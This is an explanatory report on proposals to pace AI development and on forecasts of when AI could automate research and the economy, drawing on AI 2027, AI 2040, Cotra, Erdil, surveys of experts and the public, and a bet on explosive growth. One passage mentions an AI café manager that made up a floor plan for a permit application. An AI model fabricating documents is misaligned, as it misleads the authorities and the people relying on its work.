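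The outline includes a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic will wait only 14 for now (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, 2026). Anthropic can use the model for safety and security work during the wait. The company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei calls that delay substantial, given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

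A waiting period delays progress by less than its full length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. For each new model,

days lost = waiting period × (1 − research speed with the old model ÷ research speed with the new one)

If each model makes research 25% faster than the last, a 60-day wait delays research by 12 days per model, and a 14-day wait delays it by about three days. If each model doubled the speed of research, the 60-day wait would delay it by 30 days per model.

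In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) test the proposed waiting period in a detailed model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, whereas Amodei had hoped in his September essay for an extra year or two. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

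The wait would matter more in a very fast intelligence explosion. If each model helped to build the next, a 60-day wait would allow at most six successive models a year, however quickly the company could train them. A 14-day wait would allow 26. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, a comparison that fits this limit on successive models better than it fits a general slowdown.

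A company might want a law that it won't fully follow alone because it has competitors. A firm that waits 90 days while its rivals don't may lose its lead, but if they all wait, none loses ground. Countries face the same problem. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A four-month delay would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead, unless China also slowed down or export controls held it back.

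### Which step each rule slows

Pacing rules slow research, which delays superintelligence and everything that depends on it, even in sectors with no rules of their own. But firms could go on automating work with the AI they already had, and once the new systems arrived, a pacing law would not determine who may sign a mammogram report.

Rules for particular sectors, such as New York's taxi law and the dockworkers' contract, slow adoption in one industry without delaying AI research. They depend on many separate legislatures, licensing boards and unions, so companies can't remove them all at once. Amodei wants to keep some of that variety in AI law. He proposes that states should be free to set stricter safety rules than the federal government in most areas, and that following the rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing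 the Frontier Essay*.

Some sector rules affect growth more than others. Binder notes that a fast-growing automated economy would consist mostly of construction, machinery, materials and energy, and could expand whether or not AI replaced doctors and lawyers. Protecting those professions might keep millions of people in work while barely slowing industrial growth. Permit requirements for mines, factories and power plants would slow it much more, because they delay construction.

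## Dated scenarios and forecasts by researchers

Permits, union contracts and pacing laws each delay one step towards full automation. To estimate when full automation might be complete, a forecaster has to combine every step into a single timeline. Few have tried, and their dates differ by decades.

The AI Futures Project published two of the most detailed dated scenarios. *AI 2027* (April 2025) describes what could happen if nobody slows AI down, and *AI 2040* (July 2026) proposes slowing it down. In the table, Kokotajlo's and Erdil's dates for human-level AI are medians, meaning each considers an earlier date as likely as a later one.

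| | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Automated economy | What the argument rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | During 2027 | End of 2027 | Most work by about 2029 | AI research that speeds itself up |
| Kokotajlo in 2026 | AI research fully automated by end of 2028 | Roughly a year later | No date | The same loop |
| *AI 2040* (a proposal) | Top-expert level in 2035 | 2040 | 85% of work, by value, in 2035 | A US–China agreement |
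| Cotra | Early 2030s | Soon afterwards | Around the mid-2030s | AI that learns physical skills from little data |
| Erdil | All remote work by about 2045 | No date | No date | Limits on computing power and data |
| Amodei | Around early 2027 | No date | No date; growth of 10–15% a year | Rapid research in a slower physical world |

### *AI 2027* and its robot economy

Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues wrote *AI 2027* by starting from the present, repeatedly asking what would happen next, and discarding many drafts. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains AI mainly to speed up its own research. By early 2026, its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. AI takes over coding early in 2027, then the rest of the company's research, and is superintelligent by the end of the year.

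AI 2027 describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments, each afraid of falling behind, create special economic zones in 2028 where AI can direct construction without the usual permits. OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, buys car factories and converts them to make robots. American plants make about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of them might produce 100,000 robots a month. Output is on course to reach a million robots and other machines a month by the middle of 2028, and machines do most of the economy's work by about 2029.

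In this scenario, military rivalry overcomes political resistance, and converting existing factories takes much less time than building new ones. Robot production is still very high, at a million machines a month. That is 12 million a year, more than the 5 to 10 million humanoids that Denain and Rivière considered plausible two and a half years later, although the 12 million includes vehicles and assembly equipment. To reach this output, the scenario relies on superintelligence to design the robots and run the factories.

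Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, so about four in five possible futures would be slower. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2028 when the scenario came out, and the other authors' medians ran from 2031 to 2035, as Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?*

### Revisions in both directions

AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later during 2025, towards those of FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting group that had expected research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention to cause delays. The change came mostly from a better model of automated research and less from disappointing results. The dates then moved earlier again. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder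 is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead explain a simple way to forecast this milestone. They estimate how many times faster AI makes software engineers today, subtract 1, and assume that the result doubles at a steady rate:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((final speed-up − 1) ÷ (speed-up today − 1))

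Kokotajlo estimates a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final speed-up of 20. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. The resulting date, counted from August 2026, varies widely with the estimate of the present speed-up.

| Speed-up today | Doubling time | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times (roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, from a METR trial) | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
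| 2 times (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 5 months | Spring 2028 |
| 4 times (Anthropic staff's estimate) | 3.5 months | Spring 2027 |

The three-year spread comes mostly from disagreement about how much AI helps now. Companies could measure this much better than they do. Halstead's forecast, which allows for more things that could go wrong, puts the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

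Kokotajlo's median for full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview by Luisa Rodriguez. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation by then at just under 30%, about double the earlier estimate. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a law that slowed it would make the actual dates later without proving the forecasts wrong.

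### *AI 2040*: automation before superintelligence

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. Instead, the United States and China agree in 2029 to declare their AI chips, inspect each other's data centres and pause new training. Research restarts under shared limits in 2030. AI matches top human experts in 2035 and stays at about that level while researchers work on making it safe. The move to superintelligence begins in 2040.

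In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), governments also deliberately slow the build-out by confining AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. Companies need permits for computing power and robots, and no country's economy may more than double in a year. Even so, American GDP grows by about 50% in 2032, and the share of work that AI and robots do, weighted by value, rises from about 20% that year to 85% in 2035. World output grows roughly 200-fold over the 2030s, an average of 70% a year.

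In the plan, machines do most of the work five years before superintelligence exists, using AI that is at most as capable as top experts. If the plan's economics are right, delaying superintelligence by a decade would not preserve most jobs.

Those economics depend on how fast people and robots can build machines. In the weak-link formula with an elasticity of 0.5, raising the automated share of tasks from 20% to 85% multiplies output by (0.80 ÷ 0.15)², or 28, if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. The growth cap allows only an eightfold rise in three years, so human tasks would not be the main limit. But the formula assumes unlimited free machines, whereas Binder's automated economy takes 1.2 years to double even when it reinvests everything, and about four years to double its energy output for the first time. The "slow" plan is faster than that through most of the 2030s, so its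 build-out would have to be well under way before AI reached the top-expert level.

Hamamoto reports that five of the plan's authors put the chance of something like it happening at between 3 and 15%, compared with 25 to 50% for a race at nearly full speed.

### Cotra's six milestones

Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a small change in the definition can double or triple the time they forecast. She therefore defines her milestones by asking what would happen if people suddenly left a sector. If people left farming today, output would fall to zero, because tractors and harvesters can't run a farm alone.

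- **Adequacy:** machines could produce something without people, however slowly.
- **Parity:** losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner only gets in the computer's way.

Applying these to AI research and to AI production gives six milestones. AI production covers everything needed to make and run AI, including chip factories, their suppliers and power plants.

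Cotra expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years and would not be shocked if it had already happened. Adequacy would be hard to notice, because no company would hand its research to AI that could barely do it. Parity might take another couple of years. AI companies would then have the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands, and she thinks this could bring supremacy within another year. Counting from 2026, the three research milestones would fall around 2028, 2030 and 2031.

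The production milestones depend on what such research would discover. Cotra expects the resulting AI to learn new skills, including mining and operating robots, from far less data than today's systems need. The remaining work would mostly be manufacturing enough robots and deploying AI in enough places. Adequacy in production is close to self-sufficient AI, which she thinks is more likely than not within ten years.

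In their debate, Cotra and Lee disagree about the last few tasks to be automated. Lee points out that if robots do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there to do the other 1%. Similar jobs exist in forests, on telephone poles and in crawl spaces all over the world, and Lee thinks tens of millions of people might be needed to do them. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over all these jobs at about the same time, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together.

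An economy could reach adequacy long before full automation. Machines might be able to run the chip industry by themselves, but so badly that every firm still keeps its staff to produce more. The economic reason to employ people disappears only at supremacy, when they no longer add to output.

### Erdil's case for several decades

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, put the median date for full automation of remote work about 20 years away, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten. The estimate starts from the total pay for jobs that people can do from home, which is about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and perhaps $20 trillion worldwide. AI that did all of these jobs might earn about that much.

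If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years. But revenue had recently been rising by about the same amount each quarter, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take some 250 years. Erdil prefers a path between the two, where the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. Each doubling then takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, so if the first takes a year, seven doublings take 26 years. The early internet industry slowed this way. Its revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

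Kokotajlo expects automated research to prevent such a slowdown. Erdil doubts it, because research also needs computing power for experiments and real-world data. He gave only about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for several months in the following decade without a large increase in computing power. Erdil expects very fast AI progress to come after much of the economy is automated, when higher output can pay for more chips, whereas in *AI 2027* it comes first and causes the automation. *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) also says self-improving AI could end the gradual pattern it expects.

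Erdil also assumes that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains it replaces. Erdil estimates that by about 2045, $10 trillion a year could buy some 10²⁶ calculations per second, roughly ten times the total for all human brains. *AI 2040* describes a deliberately slowed world, but it still has the equivalent of 60 billion Nvidia H100 chips in 2034, or about 6 × 10²⁵ calculations per second. That is more than half of Erdil's figure, 11 years earlier. To reach that level from the 2024 total, computing power would have to double about every nine months.

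That is slightly slower than the recent pace. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says the supply of AI computing has been tripling every year. But part of that growth comes from diverting chip production away from phones, games and other computers, a shift that can't continue long after 2030. Erdil's case is strongest if new chip factories can't make up for the lost growth.

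Events in 2026 weakened another of Erdil's arguments, that revenue per chip had stayed flat since the release of ChatGPT and might fall by 2030. Wiblin reports that the rent for an H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half after coding agents became popular in December 2025. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew at an annualised rate of 700% in the first half of 2026. The slowdown might still come. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly flat at about $50 billion in the autumn, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

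### What laboratory leaders expect for growth

Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by about early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance. In August 2026, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's own AI research, so AI progress would have to be very fast over the following few months for the prediction to come true.

Yet Amodei's growth forecast is more moderate than those of other forecasters with similar dates. At 10 to 15% a year, the economy becomes 2.6 to 4 times as large in a decade, compared with 200 times in *AI 2040*. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei says great intelligence would not transform everything at once because experiments take time, some data doesn't exist, and laws and habits limit what people will accept. This is close to the argument for gradual automation, except that he expects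 growth to reach several times today's rate despite these limits.

Other leaders have given larger or vaguer figures. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the Guardian in 2025 that the change could be ten times as big as the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times as fast. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic forecasts that output will double every year in the 2030s. His forecast is much closer to *AI 2040* than to that of Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

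### How *AI 2027* has done so far

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project checked its AI 2027 predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). By the summer it estimated 70 to 90%.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Best score of 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| AI assistants are impressive in 2025 but few people use them | Correct |
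| Leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion by June 2025 | Four months late |
| Leading company 3–9 months ahead of American rivals | 0–2 months |
| Coding automation takes off in early 2026 | Correct |
| China starts to merge its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign by summer |
| Leading company earns $55 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Anthropic at $47 billion in May |
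| AI makes AI software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 | Perhaps 1.8 times at Anthropic in October |

The last outcome is a rough calculation from METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled and METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the increase. METR compared Anthropic's pace with its earlier pace, when AI already helped a little, while the prediction compares research with and without AI. The team had considered this prediction one of its worst misses, partly because it had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025.

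Forecasters may grade their own predictions generously, but an outside check gave fairly similar results. In April 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) classed 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, four as behind, and 22 as still emerging or impossible to test.

Almost all these predictions concern AI's abilities, the computing power behind it and the companies that build it. Revenue comes closest to testing the forecast for the wider economy, since it shows that customers find AI worth paying for. In the scenario, AI also takes some jobs in late 2026, with turmoil among junior programmers, but a few job losses would fit nearly any forecast. The special economic zones, converted car factories and robots do not appear until 2028 or later.

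If events from April 2025 onward moved at 75% of the scenario's pace, superintelligence would arrive around the end of 2028 and a mostly automated economy around the end of 2030. But that pace is based on software and company finances, and there is no particular reason to expect factories to follow it.

AI's success at coding may not carry over even to ordinary business. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm where an AI manager hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply. It also made up a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no way to cook them. The bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Many new cafés run by people fail too, so this is weak evidence about the limits of AI. Still, one of the main open questions for Wiblin is whether training on tasks that a computer can check also makes AI better at messy work like this.

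### The probability of a whole chain

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to be true than specific ones, but that working through a specific story is useful even when the story is unlikely. Without one, forecasters could easily overlook that a robot boom in 2028 needs factories, permits and a reason for governments to grant them. A dated story also lets outsiders notice when a step is late.

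A scenario with several dated steps is unlikely to come true exactly on schedule. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI research is fully automated by the end of 2028, a 50% chance that superintelligence follows within a year, and a 50% chance that machines do most work within two years of that. The chance that every step happens on time is 0.5³, or 12.5%. The chance of a mostly automated economy by the end of 2031 is higher, because a fast later step could make up for a slow earlier one. To calculate it, a forecaster would need a range of possible durations for each step and an allowance for the likelihood that whatever speeds up one step also affects the next.

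Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead have published forecast ranges for automated coding, AI at the level of top experts, and superintelligence. Their summer update gives no range for the automation of the economy.

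## Surveys, forecasting panels and a bet

Several research groups have asked AI researchers, economists and members of the public about the timing and effects of automation. The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded and who replies.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave even odds of this by 2047. Others estimated the same for every *occupation*, and their even-odds date was 2116.

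An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too, and the two dates should be close together. Both questions also came with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so respondents were meant to estimate when machines could do all work, not when they would actually be doing it. Sarma and colleagues describe the 2116 date as requiring economic deployment, so even specialists can miss the instruction, and some respondents may have too.

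Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Some people may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Only the question about tasks included the instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The gap also appeared in 2016 and 2022. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a forecast from the 2016 round that full automation of labour was 122 years away.

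A subtler change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents estimated the probability that machines would be able to do every task within a given number of years, and the other half estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 17. Grace and colleagues do not know which method is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally.

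By contrast, asking about fewer tasks made little difference to the forecasts, although it should have led to earlier dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked about more than 90% of economically relevant tasks instead of every task. The median date was 2060, almost the same as for every task in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Respondents seem to have reacted more to a general idea of human-level AI than to the exact definition.

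Grace and colleagues' survey is now mainly of historical interest, because respondents had seen GPT-4 but no coding agents. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the forecast date for tasks had already moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found no newer expert survey on that scale, but prediction markets by then centred on the 2030s. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). That question, too, is about when someone will build and announce such a system, not how much work it will do.

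### Forecasts for three levels of AI

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked separately about AI's abilities and its economic effects. Their study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The participants were 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public.

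Participants estimated which of three descriptions would best fit AI at the end of 2030.

- Slow: AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. Robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes, with occasional help.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all programming jobs of up to five days. Robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can, and robots can do the dishes in any American home as fast as most people.
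- Rapid: AI outperforms every freelance programmer and can manage companies as well as highly competent chief executives. It can finish years of research in months or even days. Robots can fix the plumbing in any home faster than most people.

An ability counted only if AI was about as reliable as a professional and cost no more. This makes the rapid scenario close to AGI, although according to the instructions, regulation, social norms or slow integration could still delay its use.

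Judging by METR's latest results, AI already programs better than the slow scenario describes, but robots and cars are still well short of the moderate scenario.

The table shows each group's average probability for the rapid scenario and its median forecasts for the economy. It combines the two groups of AI experts, as the study does. Labour participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was about 62% in early 2026.

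| | Chance of rapid progress | Annual growth, 2045–2049 | The same, if progress is rapid | Labour participation, 2050 | The same, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 16% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 18% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, yet expected the economy to grow only 2.5% a year, both to 2030 and in the late 2040s. That is more than most official and private forecasters expect. If progress is rapid, the economists expected growth of 3.5%, which is below the average of about 4% between 1951 and 1973. They were much less certain about growth in that scenario, with a typical 80% range of 1% to 7%.

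Karger and colleagues attribute about 60% of the fall in labour force participation under rapid progress, or roughly 10 million people, to AI. Most of the rest comes from trends such as an ageing population. More than half of adults would still be working or looking for work 20 years after AI had overtaken people at most tasks. None of the groups forecast anything close to full automation by 2050.

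### Whether 3.5% growth fits the scenario

In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham finds these answers hard to reconcile with the scenario. Economists expect annual growth to be only 1.5 percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, even though AI would have another 20 years to improve after 2030.

An economy that grows at 3.5% a year instead of 2% is about a third larger after 20 years. In the weak-link formula with an elasticity of 0.5, free machines would need to take over about 14% of human tasks to produce that gain, if displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. Real machines cost money, so the true share would be higher. Even so, the forecast implies either that AI able to do most work in 2030 would have taken over a modest part of it by 2050, or that something else would offset much of the benefit.

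The economists gave reasons of both kinds. The most common was slow and uneven adoption, with electricity, cars and personal computers given as examples. Others cited shortages of energy and chips, or the time it takes to build data centres. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, adds that some expected human labour to remain a bottleneck in certain sectors. Trade wars, political instability, ageing and lower immigration could offset some of the gains. A few economists thought rapid progress might end in war, social unrest or a loss of control over AI.

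Cunningham doubts that the risk of disaster explains the moderate forecasts. If economists were averaging the possibilities of a boom and a collapse, the low end of their forecasts should be lower with rapid progress than overall, but it is higher. The typical economist's 10th-percentile forecast for the growth rate in the late 2040s is 1.0% with rapid progress, compared with 0.4% overall.

Cunningham also argues that if a task still holds back production because only people can do it, AI has not yet reached AGI. This is a weaker objection to the survey answers, because in the rapid scenario AI surpasses people only at *most* tasks, and in weak-link models the remaining tasks can greatly limit output. But AI would have two decades to learn those tasks. Growth of 3.5% is plausible if adoption and construction take about as long as they did for earlier technologies, but much harder to defend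 if AI can do a large part of that work itself.

Karger and colleagues suggest another explanation, that respondents kept their forecasts too close to past growth because the survey website showed a graph of historical growth beside each question. The participants with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh everything else. Some doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful measure in such a world.

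### What the economists disagree about

In 2025 Cunningham argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by splitting the variation in economists' growth forecasts into parts. More than four-fifths of the variation for 2030 came from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. Of the disagreement between economists, about 98% was over how fast the economy would grow at a given level of AI ability, and 2% was over the chance of rapid AI progress.

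That result partly follows from the small effects these economists expect. Suppose two of them agree that rapid progress would add one percentage point to growth but differ by ten percentage points on how likely it is. Their overall growth forecasts would then differ by only 0.1 points. If they agreed that rapid progress would bring 30% growth, the same difference in probability would put their forecasts almost three points apart. The finding is therefore good evidence about what divides the economists in the sample, but much weaker evidence about what divides them from people who expect explosive growth, few of whom took part.

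Participants could also have pictured different technology when they read the same scenario. Those who departed from the description mostly assumed that robots would lag behind AI that does office work, which would reduce the growth they expected. Some of the apparent disagreement about economics may therefore come from different assumptions about how capable robots would be.

A second panel gives the finding some support. In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version of the same questions. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice as high as in the main study, but expected similar growth if it happened (3.0% a year to 2030, compared with 3.3% in the main study). The two studies surveyed different economists, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

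Vaguer questions can hide this kind of disagreement. The Kent Clark Center, which polls prominent economists, asked whether AI would lead to a "substantial" increase in growth over ten years. Two economists could both agree while one had in mind an increase of half a percentage point and the other an increase of five. Daron Acemoglu of MIT commented that the uncertainty was huge, and that useful applications would take time to perfect and adopt in complex organisations.

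### Who takes part

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and the final sample includes 121, about one in 40. The questions took eight hours to answer on average, which probably put off busy people and attracted those with a strong interest in the subject. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of famous economists, such as Nobel laureates.

The economists who took part were younger and more often European than the full group invited. Karger and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to experienced and North American economists, which lowered forecast growth under rapid progress from 4.0% to 3.5%. The correction can't remove differences they didn't measure, such as how much each economist uses AI.

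The selection of respondents can also push forecasts towards early dates. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticises an earlier survey of AI experts in which 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence and only 29 were among the field's 100 most cited authors. People who choose to work on general AI are likely to think it is achievable fairly soon.

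None of these groups has seen an entire economy automated. AI researchers know the technology but have no special knowledge of factories or labour markets. When Grace and colleagues asked them in 2023 which jobs would be among the last to become automatable, more researchers named computing and mathematical jobs than any other kind, yet automation has since gone furthest in software. Economists know how earlier technologies spread, but people did most of the work of installing those technologies. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions that could be scored fairly quickly.

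Agreement among forecasters is weak evidence about dates, especially when many rely on the same historical growth rates. Their reasons are more useful because researchers can check them, for example by measuring whether adoption is still slow or chips are still scarce. Karger and colleagues will also be able to score the forecasts for 2030, which should show whether any group deserves more trust about later dates.

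### What the American public expects

An August 2026 study by Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults through the polling company Morning Consult. Respondents estimated when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find a new kind of job. The survey didn't ask them to forecast growth.

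| Task | AI can already do it | By 2030 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write routine business emails and documents | 53% | 75% | 19% |
| Build and maintain a software product | 24% | 58% | 27% |
| Run a small online business with no employees | 19% | 52% | 32% |
| Make a Nobel-level scientific discovery | 12% | 39% | 40% |

The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030. People would use it for 40% of the work it could do, and it would cut the time for that work by about a third. Someone who lost a job to AI would need about eight months to find a new occupation.

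Korinek and colleagues put the median answers into their model and got an economy close to their "substantial" scenario, in which growth averages roughly 3.7% a year from 2025 to 2029. When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly about growth over the same years, the answer was 2.4%. The later survey followed several months of rapid AI progress, which may explain some of the difference. The method probably matters too, because people who see a graph of past growth tend to continue the line, whereas a model can combine their separate beliefs about AI into a growth forecast that few of them would have guessed.

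That total also combines the median answer to each question, so it is not any one person's forecast. Individual views varied widely, with about 30% of respondents expecting AI to save no time on work that suited it and 49% expecting it to cut the time at least in half. Nearly a fifth said AI would never write routine emails as well as a professional, so some answers may reflect how much people have used AI, or how they feel about it, more than a considered forecast.

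### A bet on 15% growth

Survey respondents lose nothing if they are wrong. In August 2026 the economist Ben Moll made a bet with the philosopher William MacAskill on whether AI will cause explosive growth, and three other people joined. Moll and Alex Imas argue that such growth would require five doubtful assumptions. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of the bet.

| | Growth reaches 15% by the end of 2033 | It does not |
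|---|---|---|
| Backers and stakes | William MacAskill $10,000, Samuel Albanie $25,000, Tom Cohen $25,000 | Ben Moll $40,000, Andrew Ho $200,000 |
| Total stake | $60,000 | $240,000 |

MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest quarterly figure from at least a year earlier. This means a recovery from a recession doesn't count. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and returned to 100 a year later, it would have grown by almost 18% without exceeding its old peak. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics someday count AI systems. The stakes rise with inflation, and nobody has to set the money aside in advance.

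At odds of four to one, the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%, though that need not be anyone's estimate. MacAskill's side should put the chance above 20% and Moll's side below it, but the terms don't show by how much. If explosive growth happens, money may also be worth less to the winners because the world will suddenly be much richer, which gives people who expect such growth a reason to ask for better odds. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a post on an economics blog, regards the disagreement as genuine and sides with Moll.

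The threshold is so high that Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, in which GDP grows by 16.6% in the year to January 2030, would only just exceed it. Moll would win even if growth peaked at 12%, far above the 4–5% that Moll and Imas consider reasonable. Moll would also win if growth took off in 2034. If MacAskill's side wins, very gradual automation will be hard to defend. Full automation could still happen in the 2040s if Moll wins.
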